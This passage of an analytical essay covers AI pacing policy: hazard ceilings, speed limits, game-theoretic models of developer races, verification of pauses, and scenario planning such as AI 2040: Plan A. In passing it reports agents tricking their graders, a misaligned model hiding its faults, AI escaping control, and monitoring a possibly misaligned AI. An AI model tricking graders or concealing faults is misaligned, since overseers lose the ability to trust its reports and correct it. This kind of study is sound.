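The drop from 75% to 8% slightly understates the plan's benefit, because the two figures are based on different productivities for safety research. If safety research were only 0.69 times as productive as in the 75% estimate, the risk at full speed would be above 75%.

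Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months and would never get those services back. The loss over five years is only 13% because compute keeps growing, so even at full speed the company would provide most of its five-year total after month 30. A company would probably not survive those 30 months without outside money. The version with the smallest loss has a learning period of 7.5 months and then leaves 39% of compute for customers, but they would still lose about half of the services they would have had in the first two years. It also works only if the regulator can rule out any productivity lower than the one assumed, so better evidence about safety research would reduce the loss.

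The ceiling alone guarantees much less safety than these results suggest. A hazard just below 0.0492 for all 30 months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than full speed. The plan does better because the hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time and reaches it only at the end. Gan notes that a limit on total hazard would control the overall risk directly.

A ceiling can even raise the total risk when safety research is weak, because the company faces a lower monthly danger for much longer. In one set of calculations, Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75% and has the company slow down whenever it reaches the ceiling. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the company finishes 25 months late and the chance of catastrophe rises by 6.6 percentage points. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, it finishes 52 months late and the chance rises by 20 points.

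Rules that fix how the company uses its compute have the opposite strengths. For example, a regulator could require the company to use 25% of its compute for safety research and leave about 8% for capability research. The productivity of safety research then affects the risk but not the development dates. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, this rule cuts the chance of catastrophe by 15 percentage points. If safety research achieves nothing, the slower pace raises the chance by 5 points, entirely through added state risk.

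### Should safety work come first or last?

Gan's plan pauses at the beginning, while Bostrom would pause at the end. Gan tests the difference by adding one 12-month pause to the full-speed path. During the pause, the company moves its compute from capability research to safety.

If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results keep their value, the best time to pause is at the start, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. That is still the best time if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the climb. If half of what researchers learn from early models stops applying to the final ones, the best time to pause moves to month 2, but the gain from waiting is negligible.

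The timing changes substantially only when both happen. The best time to start the pause is then month 9, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% if the pause starts at once. This fits Bostrom's reasoning, since his windfall depends on research on the real system being both faster and more relevant. But in Gan's scenario, pausing too early raises the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points. Pausing too late can be worse, because most of the danger comes at the end and the company may exceed the ceiling before it starts to learn.

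The two models also treat danger before launch differently. Bostrom assumes that a finished system can sit safely in a laboratory while researchers study it, so the only harm from a late pause is the deaths from other causes in the meantime. Gan assumes that a dangerous model is a risk for as long as it exists. Which view is more accurate depends largely on how well companies can contain a system more capable than any they have built, and the attack on Hugging Face gives little reason to be confident that they can.

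### How far to trust the numbers

All the headline figures are based on the judgments of one group, the AI Futures Project. The 75%, the 18-month climb and the year a rival would need to catch up come from an example in its pacing proposal. Gan calls these figures judgments rather than estimates.

The figure for safety research is the weakest, because nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the risk. Gan derives the figure from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be to produce such a drop. A regulator would need to know whether the true value is more than 0.69 times this estimate.

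The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stayed the same when Gan reran the scenario with guesses of 25%, 10% and 5% for the full-speed risk, but Gan also lowered the ceiling in proportion each time. With the original ceiling, a lower risk would make both promises easier to keep. If the climb takes 36 months instead of 18, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers lose 43% of five-year services instead of 13%.

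The plan is more fragile if early safety research doesn't carry over to later models. If half of the knowledge loses its value by the end of the climb, the company's research must be 1.07 times as productive as Gan assumes to keep both promises. Gan also assumes that the company obeys the rule, that outsiders can measure the monthly hazard, and that compute keeps doubling even while customers get nothing.

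The logic of the two promises doesn't depend on any of these numbers. A regulator that limits both danger and delay is betting that safety research will be fast enough, even if it doesn't say so. Experiments could test whether that bet is reasonable by measuring how much safety work reduces danger and how well its results transfer to stronger models.

### Learning whether a technology is dangerous

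Waiting gives safety researchers time to make AI less dangerous, and it can also show people how dangerous AI was to begin with. Economists have studied this second benefit for new technologies in general. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting, in which knowledge arrives with time, from learning by doing, in which it comes from using the technology more widely. They classify a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman as a model of learning by waiting, and a 2025 paper by Joshua Gans as a model of learning by doing.

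Dangers that take time to appear call for the opposite policy from dangers that appear only at a large scale. If a drug's side effects take ten years to appear, a society can give it to a few people, wait, and avoid harming the rest. But if a side effect strikes one person in a million, a trial with a thousand people will probably never reveal it, however long the trial lasts. AI may have some faults that emerge only after long use and others that appear only when a model is large enough or millions of people rely on it. Wider use reveals faults sooner, but it may be impossible to undo.

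Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning in a model with a regulator and a company. The company may know more than the regulator and may be too eager because it gets more of the gains or bears less of the harm than everyone else. They prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up the technology in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in.

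The regulator caps deployment at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The company may go slower but not faster. Suppose the cap is a million users this year and the company stops at 100,000. An eager company would hold back only if it had learned something worrying or expected to learn something useful by waiting. Society has more to lose than the company does, so it benefits from the caution too. The regulator doesn't need to know what the company has learned or how eager it is.

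Many other rules would also protect against the worst case, but the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. That makes it easier for a company to believe the limit will last. The proof also covers a technology that becomes safer over time, as AI would if safety research succeeded.

Even the best protection against the worst case may still be poor. The regulator also has to start with an estimate of how likely the technology is to be dangerous, and people disagree about that for AI. A regulator that thinks a catastrophe very unlikely would set a high cap, which might not slow anyone down before the damage was done.

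## How do rival developers change the choice?

A developer that holds back doesn't stop its rivals. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, describes students asking why anyone is still building such dangerous technology. The usual reply is that if we don't, our rivals will. Whether this is a good reason to go ahead depends largely on how much danger a second developer adds and what anyone gains by coming first.

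### A game for two developers

Conitzer reduces the problem to a game in which two developers each decide whether to start RSI. Starting gives a developer a benefit of 1, but each start also does expected damage *r* to both developers. The value of *r* is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do to each developer. For example, if a disaster would do damage of 15 to each developer, a 5% chance of one gives an *r* of 3/4.

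In the first version the risks add up, so if both developers start, they do twice the damage that one would. The table shows one developer's payoffs, and the rival's are the same because the game is symmetrical.

| | *r* = 1/4 | *r* = 3/4 | *r* = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 |
| Only this developer starts | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Only the rival starts | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 |
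| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting changes a developer's own result by 1 − *r* whatever the rival does, so it is always the better choice (the "dominant" one) when *r* is below 1. But if both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is a net loss when *r* is above 1/2.

At *r* = 1/4, both developers start and both are glad they did. At 3/4, both still start, and each loses 1/2 when they could have had 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result that both dislike. At 3/2, neither should start even if the other does. A developer who puts the risk that high can't use a rival's start to justify its own, because starting too would only make its own position worse.

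Conitzer then considers the opposite extreme, in which a second start adds no danger. Perhaps RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which.

| | *r* = 1/4 | *r* = 3/4 | *r* = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Only this developer starts | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Only the rival starts | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Below *r* = 1, starting is still dominant, but both developers end up better off than if neither had started, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above 1, the best choice depends on the rival. At *r* = 3/2, a developer whose rival has started loses 1/2 by starting too and 3/2 by not starting. If the rival doesn't start, not starting is better. The game then has two equilibria, or outcomes that neither developer can improve on by changing only its own choice. In one, both start, and in the other,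 neither does. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if they all take part.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these extremes. If a second start added half as much danger as the first, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma for *r* between 2/3 and 1, and would have two equilibria for *r* between 1 and 2.

### The flammable house

Conitzer illustrates the second version with two neighbors who rent halves of the same house. The builders cut corners, and the walls may be extremely flammable. Both neighbors like candles, but if the walls are flammable, candles in either half will burn down the whole house. Neither would light one if they lived there alone. But if one neighbor lights candles, the other can do the same without adding to the risk.

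Conitzer calls this situation crazy and suggests that people could end up in it through habit. Perhaps both neighbors have always lit tiny, harmless candles. One day the shops have only huge ones, and each neighbor still expects the other to light one as usual. He suggests that AI developers may be just as used to everyone pushing ahead.

"If we don't, they will" fairly describes one of the two equilibria, but it doesn't show that anyone is stuck there. Each neighbor has a reason to light candles only because they expect the other to. If both come to expect restraint, neither has a reason to cheat. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player would still want to start even if the other had sincerely promised not to.

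The payoffs also determine how much a developer must trust its rival before holding back is the better choice. Suppose it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *q*. Starting gives it 1 − *r* either way, while holding back gives it −*r* if the rival starts and 0 if the rival doesn't. Holding back is therefore better when *q* is above 1/*r*. That means *q* must be above about 67% when *r* = 3/2, but only above 20% when *r* = 5. So if a second start adds no danger, the developers who think RSI most dangerous need the least trust in their rivals to hold back.

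*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Taken literally, Hassabis's answer fits the house better than the Prisoner's Dilemma. But his answer did not commit him to anything, and a developer that secretly planned to race would also want its rivals to believe it would pause if they did.

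### What the simple game leaves out

Conitzer sets the value of a rival's success at zero and notes that another number wouldn't affect his argument. That is true if the rival's success does the same harm whether or not the developer starts too, but not if coming first brings power over whoever comes second. If a developer who starts alone in the house example at *r* = 3/2 gains an extra 1 at the other's expense, starting alone brings 1/2 instead of −1/2, and staying out while the rival starts brings −5/2. Starting becomes dominant again, even though both developers would prefer that neither started. Trust can't solve this version, because each developer would start even if it trusted the other to stay out.

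The players may also disagree about the risk, and one confident developer can then be enough to bring in a worried one. Suppose one developer thinks *r* is 1/4, so it will start whatever its rival does. If a second start adds no danger, a rival that thinks *r* is 3/2 then does best to start too.

Real developers don't know exactly how far their rivals have got, and news about a rival can make a race more or less dangerous. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites research showing that a developer that overestimates a rival may put too much into capability and raise the risk. A developer that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

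### Racing for a prize

In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. An example with invented numbers shows why they might give up a lot. If two equally good developers are both careful, each has a 50% chance of finishing first, and the winner causes a disaster 5% of the time. A developer that cuts corners against a careful rival finishes first 90% of the time, but if it wins, its AI causes a disaster 20% of the time.

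A developer that cares only about its own success has a 47.5% chance of a safe victory if both are careful (0.5 × 0.95). Cutting corners while its rival stays careful raises this to 72% (0.9 × 0.8). The rival reasons the same way, so both cut corners, and each ends up with a 40% chance. But if each valued a safe victory by its rival at least 65% as much as its own, neither would gain by being the first to cut corners.

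*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that drops out doesn't stop the others from building it.

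Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the same critical size the market is on. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, limits on resources, ways for firms to commit themselves, and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances. Consolidation also has a drawback outside the model, since it would give even more power to the remaining firms.

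### Racing while watching the other side

Firms can also react to each other over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continually choose how fast to advance while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of top speed. Once the leading firm passes safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end all their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

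If the hazard is a constant *λ* whenever the leader is ahead of safety, the outcomes are:

| Hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | racing, but not lasting restraint |
| between the two cutoffs | either racing or restraint |
| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | restraint, but not a race at full speed from every starting point |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get from racing instead of keeping pace with safety. The upper cutoff exceeds it because a firm that slows down alone also loses ground to its rival. Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains from slowing down for a while even if the firm behind it never does.

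With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety research moves at half of top speed. They fall to 0.1 and 0.2 if it moves at nine-tenths of top speed, because firms then give up very little by keeping pace with it. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain as well as making AI safer. But restraint has to begin before the leader gets too far ahead of safety research. After that, the leader would lose too much by waiting for research to catch up, so it keeps racing.

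These firms care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier for firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms see each other's models only after release, one of them can speed up in private and build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of the table, restraint may then last only if the delay before the rival finds out is short enough. Outside evaluators who can see unreleased models, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, could shorten that delay.

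More transparency doesn't always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm fears that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the model's unit of time is a year, two rational firms can agree to stop at once when news of a stop takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive. When it takes between 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Below 7 months, a firm can risk stopping first, since a rational rival will soon find out and follow. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm even when a large one would help.

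### Language models in a race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models acted as AI companies in a race. In each round, two players choose between Safe, which moves them forward by 1, and Unsafe, which moves them forward by 1.5 and earns more immediately. After the fifth round, the race has a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, but may then lose everything. The chance of losing everything is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

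*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) covers the same game with human players and calculates the equilibria for players who never change their choice. If the maximum risk is below about 52%, both play Unsafe. Between 52% and 92%, they may both play Safe or both play Unsafe, as in the flammable house. Above 92%, both play Safe.

The seven models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Human players averaged 56%, but individuals varied far more than copies of any one model did. The best predictor of a person's next move was the opponent's last move.

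These results are limited evidence about real developers. Telling a model that it was a cautious or a daring executive changed its rate of Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, so the results depend heavily on the instructions. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the state after a move only 22% of the time.

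More importantly, the game has no shared catastrophe. A setback hurts only the winner, and the loser keeps its points however recklessly it played. The players also can't negotiate, and no government can intervene. The experiment is more useful as a warning to anyone who wants to use AI models to simulate an AI race.

### Promises that someone can check

A developer with a lead can hold back for a while without any agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) simulates two countries, one six months behind the other. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, it falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a 12-month joint pause. After that the follower would overtake, so a longer pause needs both countries. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7%.

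Those figures are based on the assumption that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other. If the follower keeps going until it finishes too, the leader's 12-month pause leaves a 94% risk, and even the joint 24-month pause leaves 79%. Some domestic rules are then worse than having no rule. For example, a monthly ceiling on danger lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the total risk from 80% to 97% when the follower races. The ceiling slows the leader near the end, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower catches up and both countries run dangerous systems at once.

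Gan uses invented payoffs for two governments to test whether a joint pause could last. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other waits, the one that advances gets 3.2 and the one that waits gets 0.6. A promise alone would not sustain the pause in this model, because each government gets a higher payoff by advancing, whatever the other does.

Inspections change this if the other side can restart its own program when it discovers cheating, which cuts the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. If the probability of discovery in time is *q*, cheating has an average payoff of 3.2 − 2.2*q*, which is less than the 2.5 from complying once *q* is above 32%. So inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation, though at that threshold a government that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. Both sides racing also remains an equilibrium, so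 inspections turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like the flammable house, where each side complies only if it expects the other to.

Inspectors also have to discover cheating before the cheater catches up, which gets harder as the pause goes on. At the start, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so after a year of compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the visible gap between the countries is the same. Inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of catching it, which costs more. At the costs Gan assumes, inspections become more expensive than the pause is worth after 18.9 months. Halving those costs extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling them rules out an agreement from the start. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months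 to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The dates follow from payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, so they aren't forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but once the leader restarts, it still reaches the final level first. If only the final winner mattered, that follower would have much less reason to cheat.

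A government must also be willing to carry out its threat to restart. If a race is dangerous enough, the government may prefer to let the cheater go ahead alone, and a rival that knows this has no reason to fear inspectors. When Gan puts the simulation's 80% risk from a race into the game, no amount of monitoring deters cheating for the first six months. After that, safety research has reduced the danger of a race enough to make the threat believable, but by month 10.4 monitoring costs more than the two governments will pay.

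## How do scenario exercises compare possible futures?

In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group tried to work out under what conditions it would make sense to go ahead with RSI. Its leader hoped for a list of concrete, achievable conditions. One member couldn't imagine any reasonable list and dropped out. The others were skeptical too, but over two sessions they filled a spreadsheet. Some conditions were practical, such as fixing security holes in computer systems first. Others were far more demanding, such as a deep understanding of how to align much more advanced AI. One, which Conitzer doesn't think was a joke, was that the resulting AI must not send out space probes and take over most of the universe.

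He believes the conditions varied so much because the members had different outcomes in mind. RSI might fizzle out and leave the world with somewhat better AI. If it really took off, he thinks people were imagining one of three levels:

- **Supercharged AI:** it hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily than today's models, but affects the physical world only through the connections that already exist.
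- **AI that acts physically:** it runs robot factories, builds new ones and perhaps launches probes, but people can still follow its reasoning.
- **AI beyond human concepts:** it understands the world in ways people can't grasp. Even if it wanted their advice, they would understand its choices about as well as a dog understands a move to Japan.

Better computer security would help a lot at the first level but very little at the third. So two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about precautions if they are preparing for different futures. Conitzer isn't sure that anyone has thought hard about which level is likely or what that depends on, and he would want clarity about this before RSI went ahead. Scenario exercises are meant to provide some of that clarity by having people spell out the futures they are talking about.

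### Building a set of futures

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes scenario planning as a group of methods for judging strategies across several plausible futures, which is useful when forecasts are unreliable. A common way to build the futures is to choose the main uncertainties, list the values each could take, and combine them. Five uncertainties with three possible values each already give 3^5 = 243 futures. That is too many to write up or read, so most of the work is deciding what to leave out.

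The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published an account of how it made those decisions. It began with 25 factors that could change important choices about AI. It set aside those that were mainly causes or effects of the others, such as a public backlash or job losses, and kept nine. Each is a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast, whether anyone knows how to keep AI aligned once people can no longer judge its work, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have agreed to binding limits on AI development.

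Nine yes-or-no questions have 2^9 = 512 possible sets of answers. The Centre lists four kinds of combination that it discarded:

- AI research stays unautomated and alignment stays unsolved, because alignment matters less if AI never becomes very capable.
- The United States and China start an arms race without automated AI research, because they would have less reason to.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all others, yet the US lead over China is under a year and there is no international agreement. The Centre assumed that these couldn't all be true.
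- Powerful open models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse is what policymakers need to prepare for.

The first two rules concern the same three questions and allow five of the eight possible combinations of answers. The third rule allows seven of eight combinations and the fourth allows three of four, so 512 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 210 futures remain. The third rule removes more futures than it should. An American developer that trails its Chinese rival is, strictly speaking, less than a year ahead of it, so the rule excludes every future in which a Chinese developer has a long lead and no agreement exists.

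The Centre used its judgment to narrow the 210 remaining futures to five. It grouped them into about ten storylines and showed drafts to 20 outside experts, whose comments changed the results. For example, the arms race had originally led to open conflict, and the Centre added an ending in which the two sides settle into a long standoff. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the five finished scenarios, which differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many developers control it.

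| Scenario | Initial yearly growth in the largest training run | Possible endings |
|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | 2.5-fold | AI spreads slowly and usefully, or open models fuel a wave of cybercrime |
| Big AI | 3-fold | Digital workers drive growth, or a few companies become too powerful for governments |
| Diplomacy | 3.25-fold | A licensing system holds, or a pause proves unstable |
| Arms Race | 3.25-fold | War over Taiwan, or a long standoff |
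| Take-off | 3.5-fold | AI escapes human control, or many developers share the frontier |

In the Plateau scenario, companies run short of good training data, agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, and progress has largely stalled by late 2026. Agents did learn to trick their graders, but METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that progress did not stall. It could still stall later, but anyone using the scenario now has to move its dates.

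Yes-or-no questions also don't capture partial change. The Centre's question about automated research would have had the same answer in October 2026, when AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work considerably, as in 2024, when it was doing much less. When AI is helping to improve AI, it matters a great deal whether the speedup is small or twofold. None of the nine questions is about which of Conitzer's levels AI would reach, though the one about alignment comes close.

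The Centre considered giving each of its five scenarios a probability but decided against it, so readers can't assume each has a 20% chance or put them straight into an expected-value calculation. In *The future of AI*, the Centre recommends using the scenarios to find policies that work in a range of futures. For example, a licensing rule for very large training runs might work well in the Big AI scenario, where a few companies do all the important training, but fail in the Plateau scenario, where small models that run on a laptop become good enough to do harm.

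The British government's science office, GO-Science, built a similar set of scenarios in 2026 from six uncertainties. *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves out anything the British government might do, so that officials can add a policy to each of its five futures and ask what would change. It also warns that the real future will contain elements of all five. The research organization RAND has written eight scenarios with a narrower focus on how artificial general intelligence would affect the balance of power between countries. A defense ministry may learn more from RAND's set, but someone who wants to know whether a laboratory can keep control of its next model needs scenarios in which the answer varies.

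### Letting people play the actors

The writer of a written scenario controls every character and can easily make them all behave conveniently. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the governments, companies and other actors, and each pursues that actor's goals. One example is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI.

A written scenario might depend on a company keeping its promise to pause even though it is losing the race. In a tabletop exercise, the person playing the company's chief executive might break that promise, and the other players would have to respond. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes this as an advantage of the project's own exercise. Each player follows the incentives of a role, so the resulting story is roughly "in equilibrium", meaning that no actor inexplicably fails to make an obviously better move.

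Real leaders sometimes miss obvious moves or act out of pride. One reader of that essay objected that a public insult from China's leader could change US policy on AI even though it changed no incentives. Human players can get angry with each other, so a game can include reactions that a table of payoffs leaves out. But a volunteer who plays a president for an afternoon has nothing at stake, and whoever runs the game has to decide what the technology can do. If the referee rules that alignment is easy, the players will find that racing works out fine. A game is better evidence about how people might react to a situation than about how likely the situation is.

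### A predictive scenario

The Centre's scenarios and most games explore many futures, whereas Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) followed one in *AI 2027*. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would follow, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. Once they had an ending in which companies race to superintelligence, they went back and wrote a branch with roughly the same premises in which people slow down and things go better.

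*AI 2027* states that its aim was "predictive accuracy" and that neither of its endings was a recommendation. It gave dates and numbers that other people could check, and its record so far is good on some measures and poor on others. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, recalls a common complaint that *AI 2027* told readers what might happen without offering a practical way to avoid it. Its happier ending depended more on luck than on a plan.

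### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project argues that most proposed policies fail a test it calls scenario scrutiny. In this test, the writer tries to produce a detailed, plausible story in which a policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether anyone in the story is ignoring an opportunity. If the writer can't make the story plausible, the policy probably has a problem that wasn't apparent from its summary.

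The project found such a problem in its own work. In an early draft of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Neither side would trust the other without a way to check what was happening in its data centers, and much of the necessary technology didn't exist. A policy paper could have proposed "a verified agreement" without further detail, but the story had a date by which inspectors needed equipment, so the writers had to add a crash program several chapters earlier to develop it. They also changed their minds about what real governments should do first.

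Another of the project's examples concerns legal liability, which would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In this example, a company has an AI that makes its research 50 times as fast, but it isn't sure whether the AI is aligned. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The company must either continue and risk losing control of the AI, or stop and lose its lead. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice, because the company expects either to win the race or to have much worse problems than a lawsuit. Liability might still prevent smaller harms earlier on. It also looks much better to someone whose main worry is criminals misusing AI, and writing out the scenario makes that disagreement explicit.

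Passing the test doesn't make a plan good. The AI Futures Project compares passing to submitting the blueprint required in a bid for a building contract. Nobody would hire a builder who couldn't produce a blueprint, but having one doesn't prove that the builder should get the job.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the project published its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its authors, who include Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, call it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They don't expect governments to adopt the plan, but they do predict that the consequences they describe would follow if governments did.

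In this scenario, AI dominates the 2028 US election. In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a race, about a year before AI would have started to improve itself very quickly. Developers then build stronger AI under joint supervision for roughly five years, stop at about the level of top human experts, and spend another five years using that AI to solve alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030.

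In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains the plan's four principles. Developers would buy time by keeping AI research from accelerating out of control. They would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centers, but keep customers' conversations private. Companies in many countries may catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly. The growth in computing power would have to be reversible, so that if the agreement collapses, neither side can race with all the chips it has gained.

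Under the last principle, each country would be able to destroy the data centers its rival had built since the agreement, either with a remote switch or by attacking them in a third country. For example, the United States might build its data centers in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada. An attack in either place would be less likely to start a world war.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes how inspections would work. Only a few companies can design or manufacture advanced AI chips, and most existing chips sit in enormous data centers that are hard to hide. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. Both governments would move these chips to approved sites where the other side could see how they were used. Because the expert-level AI might not be fully aligned, safety at this stage would depend mostly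 on keeping it inside these sites, under constant watch by other AI systems and by people.

Change would still be fast during this slowdown. The authors expect the economy to double every year at times, and only 8% of Americans to have paid work by 2036 or 2037. Governments would share the new wealth through a payment to every citizen.

### The rival plans

*AI 2040* contrasts Plan A with four others that a US president might choose instead.

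| Plan | What the United States does | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| A: coordinated slowdown | Develops AI slowly and openly for about a decade | A deal that each side can verify |
| B: fight China | Slows down a little and sabotages Chinese AI to protect its lead | Escalating conflict |
| C: burn the lead | Adds modest safety rules that cost a few months | A race that the United States still expects to win |
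| D: the default | Lets companies go as fast as they can | An all-out race |
| S: shut it all down | Halts frontier development, probably for years | A deal to stop |

The authors judge these plans by how well they deal with five dangers, which Kokotajlo ranks from least to most worrying: misuse by criminals and terrorists, the loss of most jobs, a war between great powers, the concentration of power in a few hands, and the loss of human control over AI. Plan D does nothing about most of them. Plan C gives safety researchers a few extra months, and Plan B gives them a little more time but raises the risk of war. Only Plans A and S offer years of extra time.

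Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, divides alternatives to the group's proposal into those that could compete with it and those that are less desirable but may be easier to carry out. The first category includes Plan S, strict domestic regulation before any deal with China, a treaty limiting the number of AI chips, and a single international project that does all frontier research. Lifland ranks Plan S clearly above Plans B, C and D and somewhat below Plan A.

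The group's estimates help to explain the ranking. Kokotajlo thinks people would more likely than not lose control in a race. Even under Plan A, he would expect about a 15% chance of catastrophe, a risk he calls Russian roulette with everyone's lives. Lifland's estimates are higher, at 28% for a verified slowdown and 75% for a race. By either person's estimates, even a good plan carries a risk that most people would find appalling.

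According to 80,000 Hours, the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports 3% to 15% instead, and says the authors consider Plan D most likely, at 25% to 50%. A plan can be worth promoting even at such odds. On Lifland's figures, moving ten percentage points of probability from a race to an agreement would reduce the overall risk by 0.10 × (75 − 28), or 4.7 percentage points.

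Much of the ranking depends on how long alignment takes. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would be nowhere near enough, because developers may have to stop and start again several times, and a misaligned model might hide its faults until it no longer needed to. If he is right, Plan C achieves very little. But if a few months of work on nearly superintelligent AI brought the large safety gains Bostrom expects, Plan C would offer much of Plan A's benefit without a treaty.

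### Does detail mislead?

A scenario has to be specific, and each event added to it makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario depends on ten events, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Readers tend to find a detailed scenario more likely, because people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns of a related mistake, anchoring, in which a first estimate shapes all the later ones. Anchoring is more likely when planners work from a single scenario.

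The AI Futures Project accepts that anchoring may be the biggest danger of its method. A story also can't easily show which parts its writers are sure of, since it would be awkward to write that the president does something "with 38% probability". The project's remedies are footnotes, published odds and more scenarios with different starting points. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of Plan A, suggested removing the dates so that readers wouldn't fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz replies that critics would have attacked the plan for lacking them.

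Any detailed account of the next 14 years is improbable, including one in which little happens, so the improbability of Plan A's whole story is a weaker objection than it seems. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI safety researcher, at first thought that the plan needed too many unlikely things to go right, but then decided that this reflected how hard the problem was. A plan should be judged by how badly it fails when one step goes wrong, and some parts of Plan A do better on this test than others. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, thinks that inspections and openness would be valuable even if governments carried out the rest poorly.

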